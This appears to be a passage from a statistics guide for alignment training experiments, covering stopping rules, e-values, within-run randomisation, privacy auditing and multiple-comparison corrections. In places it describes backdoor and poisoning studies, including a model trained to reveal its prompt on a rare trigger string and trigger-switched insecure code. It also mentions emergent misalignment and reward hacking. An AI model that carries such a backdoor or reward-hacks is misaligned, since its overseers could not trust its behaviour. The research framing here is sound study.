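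*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the chance of at least one false positive when a two-sided test at the 5% level is repeated at several looks, with equal amounts of new data between them. The chance is 8% with two looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten, and it approaches certainty if the looks never end. Such looks were common in medicine. Of the 40 cancer trials in Pocock's survey, 33 had interim analyses, and of the 38 with a response about stopping rules, 22 had no such rule.

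In a sequential analysis, the researcher can test results as they come in and keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% by lowering the threshold at each look. *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, uses the term "optional stopping" only for repeated tests at an unadjusted threshold.

### Training baselines one at a time

With one treated run, the researcher can train baselines one by one and stop once the treated run clearly doesn't stand out. Stoepker and Castro (2024), in *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values*, survey such rules. In the oldest, from Besag and Clifford, the researcher chooses a number h and a maximum number of baselines, then stops when h baselines have scored at least as high as the treated run. The p-value is h/k if that happens at baseline k, or the usual (b + 1)/(m + 1) if the maximum comes first.

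The simplest version has h = 1 and a maximum of 19 baselines:

| First baseline to match or exceed the treated run | p-value | Chance of stopping there if there is no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 50% |
| 2nd | 0.50 | 17% |
| 3rd | 0.33 | 8.3% |
| 5th | 0.20 | 3.3% |
| 10th | 0.10 | 0.9% |
| 19th | 0.053 | 0.3% |
| None of the 19 | 0.050 | 5% |

The other stopping points follow the same pattern, with a p-value of 1/k at baseline k. If the intervention does nothing, the treated run beats the first k − 1 baselines with probability 1/k, so the expected number of baselines is

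1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/19 = 3.5

A fixed design would train all 19 baselines and reach the same conclusion, because a single baseline above the treated run rules out a p-value of 0.05. The rule therefore has the same power, but it saves fewer runs as the effect grows. With normally distributed scores, it requires 13.4 baselines on average if the true effect is two run-to-run standard deviations, 17.3 if it is three, and all 19 if it is overwhelming.

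Training baselines one at a time is also slow. If each run takes a week, 19 in a row take more than four months. The lab could instead train them in parallel batches of five, five, five and four, and stop after the first batch that contains a baseline above the treated run. This takes at most four rounds, and if the treatment has no effect, it uses 6.5 baselines on average.

With a larger h, a result can still be significant when some baselines are above the treated run, but reaching significance takes more runs. With h = 2 and a maximum of 39 baselines, one can be above the treated run, and the test uses an average of 7.5 baselines when there is no effect. The rule saves the most runs when most tests will find nothing, so a lab with good reason to expect a large effect would save little. *CircaFMM* (2026), a method for detecting daily rhythms in gene activity, still uses the rule to stop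 simulations early in clearly non-significant cases.

### Planned looks and error spending

Group sequential tests can save runs when the effect is large. The researcher does the runs in planned batches and tests all the data so far after each batch, against a stricter threshold than 5%. Pocock's version uses the same threshold every time, 0.0294 for two analyses and 0.0158 for five. He illustrated it with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, treated as if five analyses had been planned. At the last analysis, tumours had responded in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The p-value was about 0.04, which would have been significant with a single analysis but not with five.

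O'Brien and Fleming's version is much stricter at the start. With three looks, the difference between the arms has to exceed 3.47, 2.45 and then 2.00 standard errors, compared with a constant 2.29 under Pocock's. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains that O'Brien and Fleming instead keep the threshold constant for the estimate multiplied by the amount of information collected so far. Their last threshold is close to the ordinary 1.96, so the final test loses little power.

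These thresholds assume normally distributed scores. If the researcher uses a permutation test instead, its smallest attainable p-value limits how early the study can stop. With four runs per arm, the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/70, or 0.0286, which just reaches Pocock's threshold for two looks. O'Brien and Fleming's first threshold of 3.47 standard errors corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0005, and a permutation test needs at least eight runs per arm to reach it.

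*Sequential Analysis* gives the number of runs needed for a two-look Pocock design with 90% power. If a fixed design needs ten runs per arm, the two-look design needs up to 11. It uses 7.8 on average if the effect is as large as planned, and 10.8 if there is no effect. So unlike Besag and Clifford's rule, it saves runs when the intervention works.

Pocock's method requires the researcher to fix the number of looks in advance. Lan and DeMets removed that requirement in 1983 with error spending. The researcher chooses a function that sets how much of the 5% false positive rate the study may have used by the time it has collected a given share of its data. If a look comes late, the researcher uses the function to calculate a new threshold. In the textbook's example, a first look planned for 66 observations takes place at 76, and the threshold rises from 0.0226 to 0.0253. The timing can't depend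 on the results, because a researcher who moves a look forward when the latest scores seem promising will get too many false positives.

Adding two seeds went wrong for the same reason. The test on three runs per arm already had a 5% false-positive rate, so a second chance at significance pushed the total over the limit. A valid version starts with four runs per arm and stops with a significant result if the arms separate completely, which has a 1/70 (1.4%) probability when there is no effect. Otherwise, the researcher trains two more per arm and calls the result significant if at most six of the 36 pairs are out of order. The overall false-positive rate is 3.9%. If the true effect is three run-to-run standard deviations, the arms separate completely at the first look 83% of the time, so the study needs 8.7 runs on average instead of 12.

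### AdaStop

In *AdaStop*, Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) turned this approach into a test for reinforcement learning. They surveyed the deep reinforcement-learning papers at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning and found 18 that used MuJoCo, a set of simulated robot-control tasks. Eleven of the 18 used three to five runs, and only three used more than ten.

Their test, AdaStop, takes a batch size, a maximum number of batches and an overall error rate. For two arms, with batches of five runs per arm, at most six batches and an error rate of 5%, it works as follows:

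1. Train five runs in each arm and calculate the absolute difference between the arms' total scores.
2. Shuffle the labels within the batch. The 252 labellings give 126 distinct absolute differences. The first look may spend a sixth of the 5%, or 0.83%, which covers only one of the 126, so the test stops here only if the arms separate completely.
3. If it doesn't stop, train five more runs per arm and add the new difference to the old one. Shuffle each batch separately, and leave out any shuffle that would have stopped the test at the first look. The first two looks together may spend two sixths of the 5%.
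4. Continue in this way until the difference exceeds its threshold or the sixth batch is finished. When there are too many shuffles to list, the software draws a random sample of about 10,000.

With several arms, AdaStop calculates the difference for every pair the researcher wants to compare and tests the largest difference. Its threshold comes from the largest difference in each shuffle, which corrects for the number of comparisons. If the difference exceeds the threshold, AdaStop marks that pair as different, removes it from the list and tests the largest remaining difference against a new threshold. Undecided pairs go on to the next batch. The chance of any false claim among all the pairs is at most 5% under the null hypothesis that the arms in a pair have the same score distribution.

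Mathieu and colleagues compared four algorithms on five MuJoCo tasks with these settings. On a task with a running robot, AdaStop distinguished SAC from each of the other three algorithms after five runs per arm. In another set of comparisons, on a one-legged hopping task, it needed ten runs to distinguish SAC from two algorithms and used all 30 without distinguishing it from a third. In the main experiment too, the comparisons that detected no difference were the ones that used the full budget. A heuristic for accepting equality early cut the runs on a walking task to ten per arm, but they haven't proved that the heuristic preserves the error guarantees.

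They also measured power by repeatedly applying the test to existing scores for SAC and another algorithm, TD3. With at most five batches of four, AdaStop detected the difference 82% of the time, using 12 runs per arm on average. Fixed designs had needed 15 runs per arm for 80% power. The results for the smallest batches are harder to trust. They report 28% power with four batches of one run per arm. But swapping labels within four pairs can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.125, so the procedure as described should never have rejected the null hypothesis.

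A larger limitation is that AdaStop, like other permutation tests, guarantees its error rate only for comparing whole distributions, not their means. Mathieu and colleagues measured how often it wrongly found a difference in means by simulating arms with equal means but differently shaped distributions, using up to five batches of five runs. The false positive rate reached about 10% when one arm's scores formed two equal clusters, and 20% when one run in ten scored far above the rest. An alignment pipeline in which a few runs go badly wrong could produce the same problem. Mathieu and colleagues advise setting the maximum number of runs per arm to at least 30, and they haven't proved how often the test gets the direction of a difference wrong. AdaStop also compares arms on only one task at a time.

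### Evidence as a gambler's winnings

The tests above follow a stopping plan. Suppose instead that a lab has trained one treated run and plans many baselines, and the first 30 all score lower than the treated run. Stoepker and Castro describe this situation for simulated draws and ask whether stopping there is valid. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) provides a method that allows stopping at any point, including one the researcher didn't plan.

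They treat the test as a betting game. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, before each new baseline finishes, bets on whether it will match or exceed the treated run. The odds are fair if the intervention does nothing. When L of the first t − 1 baselines have matched or exceeded the treated run, the next one does so with probability (L + 1)/(t + 1) under the null hypothesis. A gambler who bets all the money in proportion to some other probabilities then multiplies it by

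own probability of the outcome / null probability of the outcome

The table compares two example gamblers. One always gives the next baseline a 10% chance of matching or exceeding the treated run, and the other always bets everything on the baseline scoring lower.

| Baseline | Result | Null probability of that result | Multiplier at 10% | Money at 10% | Money if all-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
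| 1 | Below | 1/2 | 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 | 1.80 | 2 |
| 2 | Below | 2/3 | 0.9 / 0.667 = 1.35 | 2.43 | 3 |
| 3 | Above | 1/4 | 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 4 | Below | 3/5 | 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 | 1.46 | 0 |
| 5 | Below | 2/3 | 0.9 / 0.667 = 1.35 | 1.97 | 0 |

The money is an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Nobody can expect to profit from fair odds, no matter how they decide when to stop. Ville's inequality implies that if there is no effect, the chance of *ever* reaching 20 units is at most 1/20. A researcher can therefore check the total after every run, stop when it reaches 20 and claim significance at the 5% level. One divided by the largest amount so far is a p-value that stays valid at any stopping time. If compute runs out when the total is 12 units, the researcher can report an e-value of 12 and resume later if more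 compute becomes available.

After 30 baselines below the treated run, the all-in gambler has 31 units and a p-value of 1/31, or 0.032. Stopping is valid if the researcher chose that betting rule at the start. The all-in gambler loses everything at the first baseline above the treated run, and the p-value is then the same as under Besag and Clifford's rule with h = 1.

Holding some money back protects against a single unlucky baseline, but it makes the winnings grow more slowly. If every baseline scores below the treated run, the 10% gambler never gets past 3.9 units. One of the strategies Fischer and Ramdas recommend for a 5% test uses a probability of 1/55 and can't reject until 44 baselines have scored below the treated run. Their methods need far fewer draws than the hundreds a permutation test normally simulates, but when each draw is a training run, the all-in bet is usually the only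 affordable one.

### Why early stopping cannot beat the minimum

No betting strategy can reach 20 units with fewer than 19 baselines. Suppose all n finished baselines scored below the treated run, and let w be the e-value in that case. Assume the e-value depends only on which baselines scored above or below the treated run.

- If the intervention does nothing, the treated run ranks first with probability 1/(n + 1).
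- The e-value is never negative, so its expected value is at least w × 1/(n + 1).
- Its expected value can't exceed 1, so w can't exceed n + 1.

The all-in gambler has exactly n + 1 units at that point, so the limit can be reached. Sequential methods can lower the average number of runs by stopping hopeless cases early, but a significant result at the 5% level still requires 19 baselines, as in the fixed test.

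A similar limit applies to two arms. Koning (2023) proves in *Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values* that an e-value against exchangeability is valid only if its average over all rearrangements of the data is at most 1. An e-value that depends only on which scores belong to which arm therefore can't exceed the number of ways to divide the scores between the arms, which is 20 for three runs per arm and 70 for four.

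A lab that already has comparable baselines can reach the limit more easily. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (van Meer and Koning, 2025) studies this situation in economics, where researchers have a batch of observations from before a policy change and new ones arrive one at a time. The method ranks each new observation among the old ones and bets on its position. In training, suppose a researcher has ten baselines and bets everything on each treated run beating all of them. The first success turns one unit into 11. Under the null hypothesis, the second treated run then has a 1/6 chance of also beating all ten, so a second success brings the total to 66 units and the study can stop. If either treated run falls below any baseline, the researcher loses the whole stake.

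### Choosing the number of runs from a pilot

Using a pilot to set the number of runs can affect the false-positive rate only if the final test also includes the pilot runs.

Suppose the true standard deviation is 4 points, and a researcher trains three runs per arm, then three more per arm only if the estimated standard deviation exceeds 4 points. If the first estimate is too low by chance, the researcher stops and keeps it, but if it is too high, the new runs pull it back down. For normally distributed scores, the final variance estimate is on average 16% too low, and an ordinary t test at the 5% level gives a false positive almost 6% of the time.

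There are two ways to keep all the runs without this error. If the scores are normally distributed, the researcher can calculate the final difference from all the runs but take the standard deviation and its 4 degrees of freedom from the pilot alone. The t test is then exact, but with six runs per arm its critical value rises from 2.23 to 2.78. The researcher can also base the decision to add runs on the spread of the six pilot scores, without knowing which arm each belongs to. Shuffling the labels within the pilot wouldn't have changed that decision, so a permutation test that shuffles each batch separately remains valid. With two batches of three runs per arm, there are 20 × 20 = 400 labellings.

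If the researcher decides whether to add runs after looking at the difference between the arms, that is optional stopping and needs a sequential test. Even with such a test, the estimated effect is biased. In a two-look Pocock design with a standard deviation of 4 points and a first look at five runs per arm, the study stops early only if the difference is at least 5.5 points. If the true effect is 4 points, every study that stops at the first look with a positive effect overestimates the true effect.

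### Dropping weak arms

A lab with several candidate interventions can train a couple of runs of each and continue only with the one that does best. This puts most of the compute into an intervention that looks promising, but its early runs are no longer a fair sample because they were used to select it.

Suppose four interventions are equally good, each gets two runs, and the run-to-run standard deviation is 4 points. On average, the best-looking one will appear 2.9 points better than it is. If the lab trains four more runs of that intervention and averages all six, that average will still be about 1 point too good. The average of the four new runs alone is unbiased. The lab can reuse the baseline runs if it chose the intervention only by comparing the interventions with one another, because the baseline scores then had no influence on the choice.

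If the lab wants to test all six runs, it can divide the significance threshold by the number of arms it started with. With four arms, a 5% threshold becomes 1.25%. This controls false positives if the lab fixed the final number of runs for the chosen arm in advance, but the estimated effect will still be too high.

E-values allow more freedom. Fischer, Barry and Ramdas (2024), in *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values*, point out that anytime-valid p-values stay valid even if the decision to stop depends on the data for other hypotheses. The lab can therefore drop, resume or expand any arm in response to the others' results, as long as it places each bet before seeing the run it concerns. But it can't pick the largest of four e-values and compare it with the usual threshold of 20. It has to raise the threshold to 80 or use the average of the four. The average is itself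 an e-value, but it can only show that at least one of the interventions has an effect.

### What each method fixes in advance

| Method | Fixed in advance | Can depend on the results | Saves most runs when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besag and Clifford | h and the maximum number of baselines | Only the stopping point, by the rule | There is no effect |
| Pocock, O'Brien and Fleming | Number and spacing of looks, thresholds | Only the stopping point, by the rule | The effect is large |
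| Error spending | The spending function and the planned maximum | The stopping point, but not the timing of looks | The effect is large |
| AdaStop | Comparisons, batch size, maximum number of batches | Which comparisons continue, by the rule | The differences are large |
| Betting | The rule for placing bets | When to stop, whether to resume, which arms to continue | The bets suit the effect |
| Pilot followed by new runs | The final test | The chosen arm and the number of new runs | Most arms are weak |

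The freedom that e-values allow usually comes with lower power. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) simulated trials with 20 equally spaced looks at the data and a target false-positive rate of 2.5%. Testing at an uncorrected threshold gave false positives 13% to 15% of the time. Among the valid methods, a group sequential test had 86% power and an e-value had 72%, with about the same average number of patients. When results were monitored continuously, the e-value had more power.

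Few training studies will have 20 looks. If a lab can commit to two or three batches, a group sequential test is normally the better choice. An e-value suits a lab that doesn't know whether it will get more compute, or expects to change which arms it trains. Sokolova and Sokolov warn that bets designed for an effect much larger or smaller than the true one can leave the test with very little power. A lab using an e-value should therefore simulate its betting rule on plausible effects before the first run.

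## Randomising many interventions inside one run

The designs so far apply one condition to a whole run, so a study with 20 runs has only 20 observations. Some interventions are small enough to fit many into one run. A researcher can write documents on many topics, randomly choose which topics go into the training data, train once, and compare the model's behaviour on the included topics with its behaviour on the rest. This is called within-run randomisation, and its unit of replication is the topic instead of the run, so the sample size is the number of topics.

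### Twenty topics and one model

Suppose a lab wants to know whether training a model on documents in which AI systems admit uncertainty about a topic makes the model admit uncertainty about it too. The lab writes documents on 20 topics, such as drug doses and tax law, and trains one model on the documents for ten topics picked at random. It then measures how often the model admits uncertainty on each of the 20 topics. The average is 41% for the included topics and 27% for the others, a difference of 14 points.

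There are 184,756 ways to choose ten topics out of 20, the same as the number of ways to assign 20 runs to two arms of ten. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore about 0.00001. If 40 of those choices give a difference of at least 14 points in either direction, the p-value is 0.0002.

The random draw makes this test valid even though the topics' scores all come from one model and may be correlated. If an accident of training makes the model more cautious about everything, the averages for included and excluded topics both rise and the difference stays the same. An accident that affects only a few topics adds noise, but it is as likely to fall on included topics as on excluded ones. In a comparison between runs, exchangeability is an assumption about the pipeline, whereas here the lab creates it by drawing the topics at random. The p-value is meaningless if someone chooses the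 topics instead, for example by including the ten with the best documents.

Differences between topics, rather than the number of assignments, now limit the study. A model may admit uncertainty far more often about drug doses than about grammar, whatever documents it was trained on. If the topics' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, ten topics per group give 80% power only for effects of about 20 points or more. The lab can reduce this noise by scoring a second model, trained on none of the documents, and subtracting its score on each topic. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 6.7 points and the minimum detectable effect to about 9. The second model can come from an older version of the pipeline, because its scores don't depend on the random assignment.

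### Privacy auditing with one training run

Privacy researchers worked out much of the theory of this design. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the result of a computation, such as a trained model. Adding or removing one training example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. A second parameter, δ (delta), allows for rare exceptions. A proof gives an upper limit on ε, and a privacy audit looks for a lower limit by testing how well an auditor can tell which examples a model trained on. Traditional audits train hundreds or thousands of models.

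Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to do it with one:

1. Prepare a set of marked examples, known as canaries, and flip a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. Train one model on the included canaries and the ordinary data.
3. Score every canary, for example by how much training reduced the model's loss on it.
4. Guess that the canaries with the highest scores were in the training data and those with the lowest were not. Make no guess about the rest.

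If δ is zero, each guess is correct with a probability of at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

The maximum probability of a correct guess is 50% for ε = 0, 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4. Earlier researchers had also tested many canaries in one model, but they had to assume that the guesses were independent. Steinke and colleagues proved that this assumption isn't needed. Because the coin flips are independent, the number of correct guesses is no more likely to reach any given number than if each guess were independently correct with that maximum probability.

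An auditor can therefore use the ordinary binomial distribution. Suppose 80 of 100 guesses are correct. If ε were 0.96, each guess would have at most a 72% chance of being correct, and 80 or more correct guesses would occur at most 5% of the time. The auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least 0.96. A nonzero δ lowers this bound somewhat.

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 image classifier with 5,000 canaries. They trained it with DP-SGD, the standard private training method, which limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise. In the most favourable setting, the auditor could insert artificial gradients and see every intermediate version of the model.

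| Upper limit on ε from the proof | Lower limit from one run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

The canaries lowered the model's accuracy at ε = 8 only from 78% to 76%. The authors acknowledge that the stated confidence in the lower limits is slightly too high, because they tried several numbers of guesses on the same data and reported the best result.

### Why one run finds less than many

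The gap between the two columns could mean that the proof is too cautious or that the audit misses something. Steinke and colleagues showed that the audit can miss a lot. In a simulation with 100,000 canaries and an upper limit of 4.38, their best lower limit was 2.68.

*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) identifies three causes and illustrates each with a simple algorithm that gives no privacy guarantee. The first publishes one randomly chosen record, so an auditor who has to guess about many records learns nothing about nearly all of them. The topic study has a similar weakness, since a 60-point effect on one of ten included topics raises their average by only 6 points.

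The second algorithm publishes the whole dataset with probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. Even the best auditor is right only 1/2 + p/2 of the time on average. If p is 1%, 99 audits out of 100 find nothing. A training method that occasionally produces a badly behaved model could pass a single-run study in the same way, however many topics the study had.

Keinan and colleagues consider the third cause, interference, the main barrier. Their example is an algorithm that publishes only whether the number of included records is odd or even. Someone who knew whether each of the other records was included could work out the last one with certainty, but an auditor who knows none of them can only guess at random. A published total has nearly the same problem when there are many records, because it doesn't show which ones contributed to it.

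Interference also limits the benefit of adding canaries. Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, ask whether an auditor could reach any level of confidence by inserting more canaries, and analyse this as a trade-off between bias and variance. More canaries reduce the sampling error but can make each one harder to detect. In a simulation by Keinan and colleagues with a true ε of 2, the average lower limit on ε rose from 0.49 to 0.62 when eight canaries shared each model parameter instead of one. Beyond a certain number of canaries per parameter, the limit fell. Steinke and colleagues saw a similar peak when the auditor could insert only ordinary images and see only the final model. They suggest that the model could not memorise so many canaries.

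*Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) reports that similar canaries interfere most with one another. Its method starts with training examples that strongly affect their own scores but barely affect one another's, then adjusts them to make the model's internal representations of them as unrelated as possible. In tests on small image models, this reduced interference and revealed more leakage than earlier canary designs. The equivalent in a study of topics is to choose topics that have little in common.

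Pairing can also reduce noise. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the audit that pairs the canaries, includes one from each pair and has the auditor guess which. A lab could likewise pair topics with similar baseline scores and randomly include one from each pair. Ten pairs still allow 1,024 assignments, enough for a two-sided p-value as low as 0.002. But if paired topics are closely related, documents about one may also change the model's behaviour on the other, so it is better to match topics on their scores than on their subjects.

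Extra assumptions can recover some of the lost precision, as they do in a t test. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps each canary's numerical score instead of reducing it to a guess, and assumes that the scores of included and excluded canaries each follow a normal distribution. For a model with an upper limit of 8, this gave a lower limit of about 6.7, compared with 3.3 for the method of Steinke and colleagues. The auditor has to see the gradients at every training step, and the normality assumption holds exactly only under idealised conditions, such as ordinary training data having no effect on the canaries' scores.

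### Ten experiments in one pretraining run

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, applied the idea to language models by running ten experiments during a single pretraining run. Their main model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 210 billion tokens, of which the experiments changed 3.7 billion, or 1.8%. Training took 15 days on eight H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. They repeated the procedure at three other sizes, up to 2.7 billion parameters.

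Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five reproduced the main findings. One tested how much a model's benchmark scores rise when the answers leak into its training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk kept 10,000 questions out of the data and inserted others 4, 12, 36 or 144 times. The model scored about 1 point higher on questions inserted 4 times than on the unseen ones, and 19 points higher on those inserted 144 times. Another experiment tested a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. With 0.1% of the data devoted to the backdoor, the model learned to reveal its prompt when given a certain string of rare characters, and otherwise behaved much like an ordinary model.

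One of the new experiments, on mathematical reasoning, replaced 0.09% of the data with synthetic school problems. The model's accuracy on the easiest problems was 99.6%, compared with 39.2% for a baseline without the experiments. Two of the ten experiments only planted data, and the paper reports no results for them.

Running ten experiments together saves compute, but it still provides only one observation of a training run. The leaked-answers experiment has many questions in each group and a control group inside the run. The mathematics experiment compares one treated run with one baseline run, so its sample size is one per arm. The 60-point gain is convincing because plausible variation between runs couldn't produce it, but a gain of 3 points would be hard to interpret.

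The baseline had the same initial weights, the same learning-rate schedule and the same data order apart from the replaced text. The two models ended with almost equal losses on new text (2.6100 with the experiments and 2.6088 without) and accuracies of 55.15% and 55.51%, respectively, on the benchmark questions that neither had seen.

Even a comparison with a control group inside the run can be misleading if the groups differ from the start. When Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted answers only early in training and tested the model at the end, the effect was still significant for questions repeated 4 times but not for those repeated 12 or 36 times. They suspect that the groups of questions differed in difficulty. Scoring every question on the baseline model would show whether they did.

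### Testing whether experiments interact

Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if the distribution of each one's outcome stays the same regardless of which others are present. With ten experiments, each has 512 possible combinations of the other nine, which is too many to check with full training runs.

The test for interactions between experiments uses short runs. It continues training a partly trained model for 100 steps, with data from one experiment making up about 1% of the text, and then measures the outcomes of all the experiments. The test repeats this for each experiment and finishes with a run that includes data from all of them. Two experiments interact if data from one changes the outcome of the other.

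They checked that the test could detect interactions by applying it to ten common benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. The test found no significant interactions between their own experiments in the 1.5-billion-parameter model or in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

That is good evidence against large interactions, especially as most of the experiments made up a much smaller share of the data in the full run than in the test. Weak interactions could still have gone unnoticed. Nine experiments give 72 possible effects of one on another, and a test at the 5% level would be expected to flag three or four of them by chance. This test flagged none, so it is probably conservative. A hundred steps may also be too few to reveal an interaction that builds up slowly. The test could not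 cover the tenth experiment, which removed certain passages from the entire run, because the partly trained model had already seen them.

Reproducing the five earlier findings is weaker evidence that the interventions act independently, because those findings were mostly about the direction of large effects. An interaction that altered an effect by a fifth would not have changed those findings.

### Local effects and broad dispositions

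For the difference between included and excluded topics to measure the effect of the documents, two conditions have to hold:

- **Local effects:** including a topic changes the model's behaviour on that topic and not on the excluded ones.
- **No interference:** the effect of including a topic doesn't depend on which other topics are in the data.

If the second condition fails, the study measures the effect of adding a topic alongside about nine others, which may differ from the effect of adding it alone. If the first fails, the comparison can miss the effect completely. Suppose including a topic raises its own score by d points and every other topic's score by s points, and these effects add. With ten topics included, each included topic rises by d + 9s and each excluded topic by 10s, so the difference is d − s, which is zero when s = d.

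| Kind of effect | d | s | Rise in included topics | Rise in excluded topics | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Partly shared | 10 | 1 | 19 | 10 | 9 |
| Broad | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

In the last row, the documents have changed the model by 20 points on every topic, and the study finds nothing.

Emergent misalignment is this kind of effect, because it spreads far beyond the training task. If a researcher made the answers insecure in 10 of 20 kinds of coding task, the resulting misalignment would appear on questions related to all 20. An overall misalignment score wouldn't help either, because it can't show which tasks contributed to it.

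The experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests how large the error could be. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered the misalignment rate by 35.5 points on questions with matching documents and by 33.7 points on questions without them. A within-run study that used those two sets of questions as its included and excluded topics would have measured a difference of 1.8 points.

Comparing the excluded topics with a separate baseline model can reveal a broad effect, but that is again a comparison between single runs.

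### Alignment questions that fit

The design suits behaviour tied to one fact, topic or trigger. A lab could test whether removing documents about particular dangerous procedures keeps a model from learning them, provided the model can't infer them from its other training data. It could also assign each of 30 invented facts to news articles or to dialogues, and see which format makes the model more likely to rely on them. Or it could give each of 40 backdoor triggers a random number of poisoned documents to find out how many a backdoor needs. Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend the approach for outcomes that respond strongly to small changes in the data, and advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour.

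A trigger can sometimes confine a broad behaviour to prompts that contain it. Suppose a researcher prepares 20 trigger strings and trains the model to write insecure code after ten of them and secure code after the other ten. The researcher then puts each string before the same set of unrelated questions to get a misalignment score for each trigger, and compares the two groups with the permutation test. However, the result applies to misalignment that a trigger switches on, which may develop differently from misalignment without one. If the model misbehaves after all 20 strings, or after none, the groups will not differ. Testing the model without any string helps to distinguish these cases.

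### What a second run adds

A small p-value from the topic study shows that the documents affected this model. A model trained with a new seed might respond more strongly or not at all, and 20 topics in one model provide no information about how the effect varies between seeds.

In the example, the standard deviation between topics is 6.7 points, so the estimated effect from one run has a standard error of 3.0 points. If the effect is the same in every run, the difference between two runs' estimates has a standard deviation of √2 × 3.0 = 4.2 points. If the first run gives 14 points, a second result of 12 would be consistent with a constant effect, but a result of 3 would not, because a constant effect would produce a gap of 11 points or more only about 1% of the time. After a result of 3, the documents would seem to work much better in some runs than in others, and the lab would need several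 more runs to estimate the average effect.

The second run needs its own seed, and the lab must choose which topics to include. Swapping the two groups, so that the second run includes the ten topics the first left out, gives the most precise average because differences between topics cancel. But if the first group happened to have higher scores to begin with, the swap makes the first estimate too high and the second too low, so the effect looks less stable than it is. A fresh random draw is better for testing whether the result repeats.

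## Handling many outcomes, checkpoints and failed runs

The methods so far compare the arms on one score per run. Most alignment studies measure several behaviours in each model, and each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. With ten independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%.

The usual corrections raise the p-values to compensate. Bonferroni multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, without letting any adjusted value fall below the one before it. Both keep the chance of any false positive to 5%. But both multiply the smallest p-value by the full number of tests, and a few runs can't produce a very small p-value.

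### How many comparisons a few runs can support

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences within matched pairs by size, then compares the ranks of the positive and negative differences. With five pairs, its smallest two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. As da Costa and Modenesi show in *GraphNetz* (2026), Holm's correction for six comparisons raises this to 0.375, so none of the comparisons can be significant. With ten pairs, the smallest adjusted p-value is 6 × 2/1,024, or about 0.012.

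They compared four neural networks pairwise on three datasets, with ten seeds each. Ten of the 18 comparisons were significant, and all ten had an adjusted Wilcoxon p-value of 0.0117, the smallest possible with ten seeds after the adjustment. A paired t test, which has no such minimum, gave those ten comparisons adjusted p-values ranging from below 0.000001 to 0.0005.

| Design | Smallest two-sided p-value | Most comparisons that leave it at or below 0.05 | Lowest adjusted p-value for ten comparisons |
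|---|---|---|---|
| 4 v 4 runs | 0.029 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 5 v 5 runs | 0.0079 | 6 | 0.079 |
| 5 pairs | 0.063 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 7 pairs | 0.016 | 3 | 0.16 |
| 8 pairs | 0.0078 | 6 | 0.078 |
| 10 pairs | 0.0020 | 25 | 0.020 |

*Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach, 2026) re-examined an experiment that trained agents to assign electric cars to charging stations in simulated traffic. The experiment used seven seeds to compare two reward functions on four measures in six scenarios, 24 tests in all. In one scenario the newer reward seemed to do harm. The completion rate fell from 81.2% to 78.1% (p = 0.047), and the energy delivered and the number of vehicles served also fell (p = 0.031 for both).

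Holm's correction required the smallest of the 24 p-values to be below 0.05/24, or 0.0021. It was not, so none of the results was significant. Moumni and colleagues reported the three declines as exploratory and said the results were insufficient evidence of an effect, not evidence of no effect. They also found nothing significant in a wider family of 36 tests.

That was the right reading, but the wider family of tests could only make the correction stricter. Seven pairs can't give a p-value below 0.016, so none of the 24 tests could have been significant after correction. Even if the correction had covered only the four measures in a single scenario, the adjusted p-values could not have gone below 0.0625. A follow-up of 56 runs tested whether a fault in the random number generator had affected the comparison. It made eight tests on seven seeds, so its adjusted p-values could not go below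 0.125.

### Ten evaluations of the same models

The correction for multiple comparisons still applies when every measure points the same way. In Jose and Stastny's study, the reward hackers trained on synthetic documents were more misaligned than the ordinary ones on all ten components of the score. If the documents had no effect and the components were independent, one group or the other would lead on all ten only 0.2% of the time, but that figure doesn't hold if the components are correlated.

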